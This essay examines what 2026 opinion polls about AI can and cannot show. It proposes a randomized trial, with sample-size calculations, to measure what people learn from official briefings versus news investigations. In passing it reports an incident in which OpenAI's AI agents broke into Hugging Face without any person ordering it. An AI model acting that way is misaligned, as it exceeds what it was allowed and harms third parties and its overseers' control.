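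Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought in late May and early June that extinction from AI was likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to those who didn't name it, because people limited to two issues may leave out a third that worries them a lot.

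An official or editor who wants to know whether opinion has changed should therefore compare answers to the same question from the same pollster, and read the answer options before the headline.

### What the polls cannot show about the news

Two surveys make good baselines because their interviews took place mostly or entirely before the July attack. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year before. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful because most of its respondents took part in both rounds. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% in February and March to 39.5% in June and July, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible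 for the attack.

Over the same months, opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Opinions about AI can therefore shift quickly, and a survey of about 1,300 people is large enough to detect such a shift. Answers to general questions about AI's impact may change less because those questions aren't about anything specific, whereas a data centre is a definite proposal in a known place that residents can object to at a meeting.

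The September polls are harder to connect with the summer's incidents. Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac all interviewed people between 13 and 27 September. By then Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace and President Trump had called the warnings a hoax. Any change in the results might reflect the July break-in, the September argument or the election campaign, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had missed all three.

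The larger problem is that these results measure opinions, not knowledge. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but people can follow a story without understanding it, and they tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. A few factual questions would have helped, such as who broke into Hugging Face, whether anyone ordered the break-in and who told the public first. Without them, the results show at most that the summer's news did not produce a large jump in general pessimism. They don't show how much people learned from it.

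### The missing study

Researchers could measure what people learn from official briefings and news coverage by randomly assigning volunteers to four groups. One group would read an official briefing on an incident, another a news investigation of the same incident, a third both in random order, and the fourth an unrelated article of similar length. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so differences in how they later answer questions would come from what they read.

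The Hugging Face break-in would suit the trial because long technical reports on it exist. Someone who had no part in either text should write 12 questions from those reports, so that the quiz doesn't favour one text. For example:

- Did a person order the agents to attack Hugging Face? (No.)
- Had OpenAI staff seen warning signs before the attack? (Yes.)
- Does US federal law require developers to let the government test new models? (No.)

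Volunteers would take a different quiz on AI a week before reading anything, to measure their starting knowledge without revealing the main questions. They would answer the 12 main questions right after reading and again a month later, stating their confidence each time. The month-later results matter more, because few people vote or choose an AI product within minutes of reading about AI.

To compare the briefing with the investigation on a single question, the number of people needed in each group is

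*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that answer correctly. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 50% of one group and 55% of the other answer correctly, the bracketed term is 0.4975 and the denominator is 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,560.

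The researchers need to recruit more than 1,560 people per group because some will drop out. To make the results represent the whole country, they must also give extra weight to kinds of people who are scarce in the sample, which makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg's survey, in which weighting multiplied the required sample by 1.67 and 93% of respondents came back after about four months, is a realistic basis for planning. With those figures, the researchers would need 1,560 × 1.67 ÷ 0.93, or about 2,800 people per group.

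| What the trial has to detect | People per group before allowances | Total for four groups after allowances |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference on one question | 1,560 | 11,200 |
| A 5-point difference in the average score on 12 questions | 250 | 1,800 |
| A 5-point gap between the effect of both texts and the sum of their separate effects, on one question | 3,140 | 22,600 |

The second row uses the formula *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5², which assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The researchers should check that assumption in a small pilot. Luck affects an average over 12 questions much less than it affects one answer, so this version needs only about a sixth as many people. A newspaper and an agency could afford it together. A sample recruited just for this study would probably lose more than 7% of its members in a month, and the researchers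 should allow for that too.

Evaluators should publish the questions, the main comparison and the analysis plan before they begin. Otherwise an agency whose campaign did badly on knowledge could claim success on calibration instead.

### What the trial could not settle

The trial would compare one briefing with one investigation, so the result might depend on how well each writer happened to do. Researchers would need several of each before they could say much about governments and the press in general. The briefing might also be unrealistically good if officials wrote it for the trial and knew it would be graded.

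Volunteers in a study would read what the researchers gave them, but at home many people would never open the briefing, and a paywall would keep others from reading the investigation. A text that teaches its readers well but reaches 1% of the population may inform fewer people than a mediocre item on local television. To estimate how many people would read a text on their own, researchers could send some people only a link and record how many read the page.

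The trial also starts after the facts have come out. Both texts would explain the same incident, although in real life one of them might never have been written because officials kept the evidence secret or no insider called a reporter.
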